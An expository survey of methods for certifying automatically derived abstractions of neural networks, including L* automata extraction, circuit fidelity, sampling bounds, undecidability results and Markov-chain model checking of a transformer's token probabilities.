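# Can Automatically Derived Abstractions of an AI Model Certify Their Own Validity?

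## What it takes to certify an abstraction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts so that the outputs fit a body of data. Anyone who has the file can inspect the parameters, but can learn almost nothing from reading them about what the network will do or why. Researchers therefore often study a simpler object in the network's place. This object may be an automaton (a machine with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them), a Markov chain (the same, with a probability attached to each move), a circuit (a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own), a causal model with a handful of variables, or a rule in plain English. The network under study is the *target model*, and the simpler object is an *abstraction*.

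Researchers can make abstractions by hand. At Anthropic, researchers asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they swapped it for one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this kind of tracing takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt, while a production model has millions of internal features and runs billions of times a day. So researchers have written programs that derive the abstraction automatically. Such a program can also report a score or a proof of how good its abstraction is, but it is far from clear how much that report can be trusted when no person wrote or checked the abstraction.

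### Fidelity, specifications and certificates

*Fidelity* is how closely the abstraction agrees with the target model on a stated set of inputs or interventions. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value that lets a researcher see how the output responds; putting California in place of Texas was one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the definition as a formula. Draw an input $X$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an intervention $I$ from a distribution $\Pi$, apply them to the target model and to the abstraction, and record the disagreement $Z$ between the two outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Fidelity is then

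$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}[Z].$$

Someone has to choose both distributions, and the choice changes the claim. One of Asiaee's tests gives each of the abstraction's variables a probability $p$ of being overwritten with its value from a different input, and makes the matching change inside the network. A fidelity of 0.95 would mean something different at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.5$, because the test is much harsher when it overwrites five times as many variables on average.

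The *domain* of a guarantee is the set of inputs or interventions over which it should hold. A *counterexample* is an input or intervention on which the abstraction and the target model disagree. One counterexample refutes a claim of exact agreement but only weakens a claim about average agreement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact agreement, which requires $g(x) = h(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain, where $h$ is the complex model and $g$ is its simpler surrogate.

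A *specification* is a precise statement of the property to check. It may concern the abstraction itself ("it gives the same output as the network on every input"), or it may concern the network, with the abstraction used to check it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how engineers use an abstraction to check a real system. They bound the distance between the two, tighten the requirement by that distance, and run a model checker, a program that works through every possible behaviour of the abstraction. Suppose a system may fail at most 1% of the time and the abstraction's failure rate is within 0.2 percentage points of the system's. The model checker then has to show that the abstraction fails at most 0.8% of the time.

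A *certificate* is evidence for a claim that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 8,051. The program or party that accepts or rejects a certificate is the *checker*. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$ and a witness $w$. The checker accepts the three if $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$.

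A method is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, provided its stated assumptions hold. Even a checker that rejected every claim would be sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a method useful. More importantly, a sound method can keep issuing certificates when an assumption fails. These are *void certificates*, which guarantee nothing but may look exactly like good ones.

### Three readings of the question

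The claim that an abstraction can certify its own validity has three readings. The weakest is that the abstraction agrees with the target model wherever the two were compared. A stronger reading adds that this agreement covers the right domain. The strongest also adds that the property that was checked is the one that matters.

An abstraction can agree closely with a model on some inputs and poorly on others. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears once. The study compared the model with four circuits for this task, one traced by hand and three extracted by programs. With average values in place of the rest of the network, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that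 the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. They can therefore help someone predict the model's right answers, but are a poor guide to why it fails. A score averaged over all prompts barely reflects this problem because errors are rare (225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts). Restoring 63 omitted pieces to the hand-made circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

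*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines an explanation relative to a distribution, and requires it to predict the model's output only for samples from that distribution. Its example is an image classifier that seems to distinguish cows from camels but actually distinguishes meadows from deserts. As long as the cows stand in meadows and the camels in deserts, both descriptions predict every output.

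*Adequacy* is whether the abstraction answers the question its user cares about, and fidelity alone does not guarantee it. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. For example, a program can prove that the evidence covers exactly 82.3% of a weighted set of claims, but it cannot prove by the same means that a legal brief built on those claims is sound.

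Even among measurable properties, high agreement on one is weak evidence of agreement on another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models in pairs to see when an open model could stand in for a closed one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the median squared correlation between two models' leanings towards yes or no was 0.72, but for the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt it was 0.45. Models that agreed on the answer often differed on which part of the text produced it. The stand-ins in this study were large networks rather than simplifications, but an auditor would make the same mistake with an automaton by relying on matching outputs to show matching reasons.

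### Five ingredients

Certifying an abstraction requires the abstraction itself, a hypothesis class, a specification, a domain and a checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) similarly defines safety guarantees for whole AI systems relative to a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Abstractions add the *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate abstractions that a method can consider. A program that searches only among small decision trees will return the best one it finds, even if no tree of that size resembles the network. A proof that no other candidate does better shows that the tree is the best in its class, but not that it resembles the network.

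A certificate depends on assumptions that it does not prove. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four for a proof of a program's safety: the verifier is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the deployed system. The verifier's soundness is a technical matter, and a designer can make it easier to trust by having a small separate checker re-derive every fact. The system in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) does this, so bugs in 5,352 lines of untrusted code cannot cause a false acceptance. But people must judge for themselves whether the definitions capture what they mean by safety.

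An assessment of any automatic method, from learned automata to explanations written by language models, must therefore identify which of the five ingredients a person supplied. Asiaee's procedure, for instance, starts with a given candidate abstraction and a map between its variables and the network's, and the evaluator declares the distributions of inputs and interventions. The procedure adds a statistically valid statement about that candidate over those distributions. Such human input isn't a defect, since someone has to say what they want to know, but it is a mistake to credit a certificate with an ingredient that it assumed.

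### When a check is circular

A check is *circular* if it would pass even when the abstraction is wrong, because it reuses the data, assumptions or errors that produced the abstraction.

Statisticians call the data version of this problem double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in the firing of a group of neurons, then divide the neurons by their initial activity and find a significant increase among the quiet ones. Random fluctuation alone could produce that increase, since neurons that happen to be quiet at one moment tend to be less quiet at the next. But reuse is not always a fault, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the blanket rule against using data twice is wrong. Whether reuse undermines a check depends on whether a wrong abstraction would have failed it.

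Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared data. Šekrst and Geld examine the natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks adapted from the target model. One network turns an internal state of the target model into an English description, and the other turns the description back into a state. The description scores well if the recovered state is close to the original. For example, a description might say that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about vocabulary may be enough to recover the state. If the rest were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the recovered state, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

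Šekrst and Geld ask instead for a check that could refute the explanation. The Dallas experiment comes close, because a feature that had nothing to do with Texas would have given no reason to expect "Sacramento". It falls short because the features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude. The definition of circularity also suggests an easy way to test any check, which is to give it a deliberately wrong abstraction whose error the original data would not reveal and see whether the abstraction still passes.

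### An example with three bits

Suppose a target model takes three bits and outputs bit 1 XOR bit 2, which is 1 if exactly one of those two bits is 1. Bit 3 has no effect. A program has to propose a rule for the model from records of only the four inputs where bit 3 equals bit 1.

| Bits 1, 2, 3 | In the records? | Target model | Bit 1 XOR bit 2 | Bit 3 XOR bit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
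| 0, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules score 4 out of 4 on the recorded inputs, and so would 14 others of the 256 functions that map three bits to one. Collecting more records of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules. Holding some records back for testing would not help either, because those records also have bit 3 equal to bit 1, so the wrong rule passes. This check is circular because it relies on the same assumption as the derivation, even though it never uses a record twice.

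The rule "bit 1 XOR bit 2" matches the model on all eight inputs, and "bit 3 XOR bit 2" matches it on four. A program can generate the inputs, run the model and count the matches, so enumeration can establish fidelity without a human author. Kang and Kim observe that checking every case is a proof rather than a test, because it leaves no case unchecked. It would still be a proof if the program had used the same eight inputs to choose its rule, since a wrong rule would fail on at least one of them.

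The hypothesis class also matters. If the program could consider only rules that read bits 2 and 3, it might well return "bit 3 XOR bit 2" with a perfect score on the records. But every rule in that class scores exactly 4 on the full set of eight inputs, because flipping bit 1 flips the model's output but not the rule's. Checking all eight inputs would therefore show that the returned rule is wrong, but no other rule in the class does better.

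The enumeration also doesn't show which inputs matter. If the hardware copies bit 1 into bit 3, the four unrecorded inputs never occur and both rules predict the model perfectly. If bit 3 comes from somewhere else, "bit 3 XOR bit 2" fails whenever bits 1 and 3 differ. If bits 1 and 3 are equal with probability $q$, the fidelity of that rule is exactly $q$. Giving all eight rows the same weight sets $q = 0.5$, which the enumeration does not justify.

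*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with more at stake. A translation model renders "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron drives the masculine form. In toy training data where every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects males" fit equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it detects males, its role implies no bias. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs can distinguish the two explanations, and someone has to decide that such sentences belong in the domain.

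An explanation can match a model's output on every input without establishing which computation the model performs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its possible circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched for parts of the network that behave like them under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches. All these explanations are acceptable if the specification concerns only outputs, but if it concerns which computation the network performs, most of them contradict one another and a perfect score is not enough to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a similar case from published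 research, in which two studies of the same model on the same algorithmic task gave explanations that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other.

Enumeration also quickly becomes infeasible. Each extra bit doubles the number of inputs to check, and at 300 bits there are about $10^{90}$. Random sampling avoids checking them all. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 18,445 independent tests are enough to estimate average fidelity to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the domain. But GPT-2 small made errors on fewer than 1% of the prompts in the name task, so this test might not distinguish a circuit that reproduced none of those errors from a perfectly faithful one. A proof can cover inputs without listing them, and researchers have attempted such proofs for circuits. A program can also search for inputs on which a proposed abstraction is likely to fail.

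## Finite automata learned from neural networks by queries

Automata learning builds an abstraction by proposing a candidate, searching for an input that refutes it, and using that input to propose a better one. A *deterministic finite automaton* consists of a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set $Q$ of states, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving after each symbol to the state that $\delta$ gives, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state in $F$. Its *language* is the set of strings it accepts. A language is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

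### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

Suppose the language contains every string of a's and b's without two a's in a row. L* first queries the empty string, a and b. All three belong to the language, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The teacher returns the counterexample aa. L* then uses the last letter of aa as a test suffix and checks whether each string still belongs to the language after an a is added. The empty string does but a does not, so the two must lead to different states. The string aa needs a third state because, unlike the other two, it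 is not in the language.

| String | In the language? | In the language with an a added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | 1 |
| a | yes | no | 2 |
| aa | no | no | 3 |
| b | yes | yes | 1 |
| ab | yes | yes | 1 |
| aaa | no | no | 3 |
| aab | no | no | 3 |

The table also gives the transitions. For example, ab has the same answers as the empty string, so reading b in state 2 leads back to state 1. L* proposes this three-state automaton and the teacher accepts it after membership queries on 11 different strings and two equivalence queries. If the language is regular, L* finishes with the smallest correct automaton.

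That guarantee depends on the equivalence queries. The first three membership answers were all consistent with a wrong automaton, and nothing revealed the error until the teacher returned aa as a counterexample. L* assumes a teacher that can verify its result, since it doesn't do so itself.

### A network as the teacher

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a *state vector*, a list of numbers that carries information about what it has read so far, and a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the last vector. A program can answer any membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder to answer. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a network might differ from the proposed automaton on only one string, so a verifier that sees only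 the network's outputs must in the worst case query every string in the domain.

Engineers who learn automata from other black-box systems often use conformance testing instead. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the best-known version, the W-method, which generates a finite set of test strings from the proposed automaton. Any system that passes the tests and has no more states than the automaton must agree with it on every string. A system with more states can pass the tests and still disagree. For the one-state automaton in the example, the test strings are just the empty string, a and b, and the three-state language passes all of them. Someone therefore has to supply a bound on the system's number of states, and the obvious bound for a neural network is too large to be useful. A state vector of 100 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can take up to $2^{3200}$ values.

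Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's state vectors to look for counterexamples instead. Their program divides the space of state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. To find the transitions, it takes the first vector that reaches a region, feeds the network each symbol in turn, and records the region where the new vector lands. It then walks through this second automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel, looking for conflicts.

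Sometimes the network and the hypothesis classify a string on the path differently, and the program gives that string to L* as a counterexample. In other cases, two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis. L* only proposes automata with no redundant states, so some suffix $s$ makes the hypothesis accept one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and reject the other. The partition automaton must classify both the same way, so at least one of the two automata disagrees with the network on $w_1s$ or $w_2s$.

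The program finds out which by running the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the network gives a different answer from the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the network classifies the two strings differently, so the region contains vectors that behave differently. The program then splits the region with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side, and restarts the walk. When a walk finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the hypothesis.

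In the example, suppose that L* has proposed the three-state automaton as its hypothesis and the partition still has only one region. The empty string and a share that region, but the hypothesis puts the empty string in state 1 and a in state 2. Appending the suffix a to each gives a, which the hypothesis accepts, and aa, which it rejects. A network that has learned the language does the same, so the program keeps the hypothesis and splits the region.

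Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the program has run the network on it. Every state of the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual strings, so a large automaton is evidence of a complicated network. The evidence is weaker when the method accepts a hypothesis, because, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between the hypothesis and the partition automaton does not guarantee that either matches the network.

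### What the method found

Weiss and colleagues first trained a network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, small languages of 0s and 1s that serve as a standard benchmark. The program recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the program accepted an automaton for exactly the intended language for 36 of them. An older method that split every dimension of the state space in two before starting often produced automata with more than 60,000 states, and its automata still lacked transitions for nearly all strings of length 1,000.

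Balanced parentheses with letters mixed in, such as (a(b)), were a harder test. No finite automaton accepts exactly this language, because that requires tracking unlimited nesting. The researchers trained two common recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, until each classified all of its roughly 45,000 training strings correctly. L* then produced a series of automata that were correct to increasing nesting depths. After 400 seconds, the partition method had reached depth 8 on both networks, and its automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random strings as the source of counterexamples instead of the partition, L* reached only depth 2 on the GRU (87.12% agreement) and depth 3 on the LSTM (94.19%). The partition method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, an error that its training accuracy had not revealed.

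Other networks were much further from what their designers intended. One LSTM had classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the program found that the LSTM also wrongly accepted 25.net and 5x.nem. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. The program never found a good automaton for this network. After 178 seconds L* produced one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings.

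One network was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. It too scored 100% on its training and test data. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the intended automaton. The program kept comparing this automaton with the network for another 85.4 seconds, then found that the network accepted aca11, which has no 2. By the end of the 400-second run, the automaton had 118 states. A user who had set a one-minute limit would have received a plausible automaton that described what the designers intended, not how the network behaved.

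### How the check can stop too early

The language without aa also shows how the partition check can fail. If the program starts with a single region and the one-state hypothesis that accepts everything, the walk covers only the empty string, a and b, and the network accepts all three. Both automata have one state, so they cannot conflict, and the program accepts the hypothesis even though aa is a counterexample. The check is circular to the extent that the hypothesis and the partition both make the mistake of treating all strings alike, and the program runs the network only on the few strings that the walk reaches.

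Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards against this danger. The user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the program tries both on every hypothesis. The first split also deliberately cuts the state space along about ten dimensions at once. The longer version of the study, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)*, reports a test without such safeguards. In most settings, the average number of counterexamples fell almost to zero because the program immediately accepted most of the first hypotheses. Accuracy also dropped sharply. Much of the method's reliability therefore came from heuristics outside the comparison of the two automata.

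The safeguards don't always work. For one of the 54 networks trained on random languages, the program accepted a two-state automaton although the target had five states. In its group of three networks, the automata agreed with their networks on an average of 92.96% of strings of length 10. If the other two automata were nearly perfect, as most were, this one agreed with its network on only about 79% of them. The researchers suggest using a finer initial split when sampling shows that an automaton is too simple, but noticing the problem then requires a separate check.

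Later work supports using a separate check. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues replaced the partition with conformance tests guided by the current hypothesis. These tests do not need access to the network's internal states, and they found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had learned. The choice of learner matters less. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L* with another algorithm, KV, and explained that both produce the same automaton if testing finds every counterexample. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on the tests, while KV makes it easier to stop early when a network's behaviour is not regular.

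### Accepting a hypothesis after random tests

Random sampling offers something that the partition method lacks, a guarantee with a number attached. The user chooses a distribution over strings, an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the rule for the $i$-th hypothesis, which is to accept it if the program finds no counterexample among

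$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

independent random strings.

The formula comes from bounding the chance that a wrong hypothesis passes the test. If a hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings, the chance that $n$ random strings all miss the disagreement is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With $n = n(i)$ this bound is $\delta/2^i$, and the sum over all $i \ge 1$ is at most $\delta$. The term $i \ln 2$ is needed because hypotheses are tested one after another, and each wrong one could pass. An automaton that passes is *probably approximately correct*.

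For an error tolerance of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the first hypothesis must pass 369 random strings and the tenth must pass 993. Like the bound that Asiaee uses for average fidelity, these numbers do not depend on the size of the domain, and the program uses only the network's outputs. Neither the hypothesis nor the network's internal states influence which strings the test draws, so it avoids the circularity that the partition check can have. The test works well on simple languages. In the extended study, random sampling alone recovered all seven Tomita grammars in about 10 seconds each.

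The guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, and it allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ even there. Suppose a network has learned the language of balanced parentheses perfectly, and a hypothesis is correct only up to depth 2. If the program draws strings of ten characters uniformly from the 26 letters and two parentheses, the network and the hypothesis classify about one string in three million differently. The hypothesis would almost certainly pass 993 tests, and this would be consistent with the guarantee, because its error is far below 1%. To make $\varepsilon$ small enough to rule it out, the program would have to draw about 11 million strings for the first hypothesis alone. For a hypothesis that is correct up to depth 3, the disagreement falls to about one string in ten billion.

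A different distribution would help, such as one that deliberately generates deeply nested strings. But to choose it, someone has to know already that the automaton is likely to fail on such strings. The same problem arises if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the network's users write strings that look nothing like random ones.

### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved limits on algorithms that decide equivalence exactly for recurrent language models, which give each string a numerical weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their strongest results concern networks with unlimited numerical precision and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The automata are probabilistic except in the third row below,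 where an ordinary one is enough. A network is *consistent* if the weights it assigns form a probability distribution over all strings.

| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do network and automaton give every string the same weight? | ReLU | undecidable |
| How far apart are they, on any distance measure? | ReLU | not computable |
| Does the automaton accept any string whose network weight reaches a cut-off $c$? | ReLU | undecidable |
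| Do they give the same weight to every string up to length $m$? | ReLU | decidable, but EXP-hard |
| Does any string's weight differ by more than $c$? | consistent, any computable activation | decidable |
| Does any string's weight differ by more than $c$, up to a length limit? | consistent, any computable activation | decidable, but NP-hard |

*Undecidable* means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof of the first result turns an arbitrary computer program into a network that simulates it. The network gives the same weights as a fixed one-state automaton if and only if the program runs forever. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The second result follows from the first because the distance between a network and an automaton is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

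The positive result for consistent networks comes from an algorithm that lists strings one by one and compares their weights until the listed strings carry at least $1-c$ of the probability under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ in either model, so its two probabilities differ by at most $c$. However, the list may be very long. EXP-hardness rules out any algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP-hardness makes such an algorithm very unlikely.

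These theorems do not quite cover the networks that Weiss and colleagues studied, which accept or reject strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can decide if an ordinary finite automaton accepts exactly the strings whose network weight reaches a cut-off. Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so a network has finitely many states and equivalence is decidable in principle. But Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that their NP-hardness result still holds for these networks, as well as for GRUs and LSTMs.

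The theorems also don't rule out a proof for a particular trained network, only a single procedure that works for every network. One counterexample proves that an automaton is wrong about an accept-or-reject network, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Because no procedure works for every network, there may be no comparably simple evidence when the automaton is right.

### Transformers and nested languages

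Most language models are now transformers, which process all the symbols of an input together and have no state vector that passes from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) construct a substitute for this vector in models that classify whole strings. Such a model adds a marker at the start of each input and bases its decision on the vector at that position in the last layer. They treat this vector as the state, and its change when the string grows by one symbol as a transition. They approximate these transitions with a continuous-state automaton, then apply L* and the partition method to that automaton. They call the transitions a "simulation" rather than a true depiction of how transformers work. The approximation is another possible source of error, and the evidence that the final automaton matches the transformer is how often the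 two agree on a dataset.

da Silva and Yovine avoid internal states altogether and use the sampling rule. They learn grammars for nested languages, in which each symbol has a fixed role as an opening bracket, a closing bracket or neither. An earlier learner of this kind assumed that the target rejects every malformed string, so it filled in "reject" for such strings without running the network. When da Silva and Yovine applied this learner to a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, it returned the exact two-rule grammar after 136 membership queries.

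The transformer had not learned that grammar, which described only part of its behaviour. The researchers added a monitor that did submit the malformed strings to the transformer, and the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 that came up. When they then let the learner use these answers, it made 12,001 queries about malformed strings. The transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them, with errors split fairly evenly between extra opening and extra closing brackets. The learner's search determined which strings came up, so these figures do not give the transformer's error rate over all malformed strings.

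The sampling guarantee is mathematically correct, but it could not have exposed the problem, because the original learner's test compared each hypothesis with a modified target that rejects all malformed strings by definition. The test drew new random strings each time but kept the assumption that had produced the grammar, so a certificate from it would have been invalid as a claim about the transformer on all strings. The monitor is informative mainly when it finds a malformed string that the target accepts. On 15 targets that were nested languages, it made 24,228 queries about malformed strings and found no acceptances. That does not bound the error rate, for the same reason that the number of acceptances does not measure it.

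*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines without queries, using only the sequences of steps recorded in logs of language-model agents. The machines help to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. When used as a memory of past workflows, they beat a rival method on all eight datasets. Good predictions are evidence that the machines are useful, but logs alone cannot show that a machine permits sequences the agent could never produce. That would require testing whether the agent can produce sequences that the machine permits but the logs lack.

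Agarwal and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. They start from a transformer with one attention layer and derive a *weighted automaton*, whose transitions carry numbers so that it can represent probabilities. They use a table much like the one in L*, with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each entry is the model's numerical output on the combined string. If the full table has rank $d$, meaning that scaling and adding $d$ of its rows can produce all the others, then a weighted automaton with $d$ states reproduces the model exactly. If the table is only close to rank $d$, the error on strings up to a chosen length $\theta$ has a bound that grows with the discrepancy.

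They also propose a statistical test of whether a black-box model's output distribution is close to that of a given automaton, and call it a "certificate of abstraction". Unlike the rule for accept-or-reject networks, this test takes more work when there are more possible strings. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to $k$, the number of strings up to length $\theta$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{14}$ strings of up to three tokens. Because the number of samples grows exponentially with string length, the researchers have not yet run the method on a real transformer. They list ways to reduce this number as future work.

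## A Markov chain built from a transformer's own token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program that can read these probabilities does not have to estimate them from samples, and can multiply them along a string to get the exact chance that the model will generate it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses these probabilities to build a Markov chain for each input, and proves a limit on how far the chain's results can be from the model's.

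A *discrete-time Markov chain* consists of a set $S$ of states, a start state $s_0$, a table $\mathbf{P}$ of transition probabilities, and a labelling $L$ that marks some states with properties such as "complete plan". The probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A *reachability probability* is the probability that the chain ever enters a state with a given label.

In this method, each state is the whole string of tokens generated so far. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on that string and the input, so the chain meets the Markov condition automatically.

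### Extracting the chain

The full chain would be far too large. A model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens can write about $3 \times 10^{34}$ different strings of 20 tokens. The extraction program therefore starts from the empty output and expands only the likely continuations, one level at a time. A token gets its own state if its probability at that step is at least 0.5%. The program sends all other probability to *absorbing sinks*, which are states that the chain cannot leave:

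- The low-probability sink receives tokens below 0.5%, along with any path whose total probability has fallen below 1 in 10,000.
- The invalid sink receives strings that break a grammar supplied by the user.
- The truncated sink receives strings that are still unfinished after 20 tokens.

The program never rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps to make up for those it diverts. It then passes the chain to PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems. Every step lengthens the string, so the chain has no loops, and PRISM can work backwards from the end states. Each state's reachability probability is the average of its successors' reachability probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities.

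The result is a separate chain for each input. Unlike an automaton learned by L*, it doesn't summarise how the model behaves across inputs.

### A guaranteed interval

Let $\varphi$ be a property that only complete strings can have. Write $P_M(\varphi)$ for the probability that the model's output has the property and $P_D(\varphi)$ for the chain's value. Spieker and colleagues prove that

$$P_D(\varphi) \le P_M(\varphi) \le P_D(\varphi) + P_D(\text{low probability}) + P_D(\text{invalid}) + P_D(\text{truncated}).$$

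The lower bound holds because every complete path in the chain is a string that the model can generate, with the same probability. The probabilities of some of the strings that have the property cannot add up to more than the total for all of them.

If a string has the property but is missing from the chain, its path must have left the chain at some point, where the program sent its probability to one of the three sinks. At worst, all the probability in the sinks belongs to such strings, so the chain's value plus the probability in the sinks is an upper bound on the model's value.

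The interval is narrower if the grammar is *prefix-closed*, meaning that adding tokens can never repair a string that breaks it. Strings in the invalid sink then cannot end up with the property, so the middle sink term drops out of the upper bound.

In an invented example, a model plans how to make a metal part. A plan is correctly ordered if it starts with casting and any polishing comes last. The grammar rejects empty plans, and the threshold is 5% instead of 0.5%.

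| String so far | Next token | Probability at this step | Probability of the whole path | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | cast | 0.90 | 0.90 | expanded below |
| (empty) | end | 0.06 | 0.06 | invalid |
| (empty) | polish | 0.04 | 0.04 | low probability |
| cast | drill | 0.50 | 0.45 | expanded below |
| cast | end | 0.40 | 0.36 | complete plan |
| cast | five others at 0.02 each | 0.10 | 0.09 | low probability |
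| cast, drill | end | 0.80 | 0.36 | complete plan |
| cast, drill | ten others at 0.02 each | 0.20 | 0.09 | low probability |

Both complete plans are correctly ordered, so the chain's value is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The low-probability sink holds 0.22 and the invalid sink holds 0.06. By the theorem, the model's true probability of a correctly ordered plan is between 0.72 and 1. If the grammar is prefix-closed, the upper limit falls to 0.94.

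### Why a zero does not rule out violations

The chain in the example gives misordered plans a probability of zero. But suppose that whenever the model starts with "polish", it continues with "cast" and stops. It would then produce a misordered plan 4% of the time, and the chain would omit these plans because the program diverted "polish" at the first step.

The theorem still holds, since it places the probability of a misordered plan between 0 and 0.22, but the chain's value of 0 is only the lower bound. Reporting the chain's value alone is cautious for a desirable property, because it understates how well the model does, but for a violation it understates the danger. A value above zero proves that the model can commit the violation, while a value of zero proves only that no string in the chain contains it.

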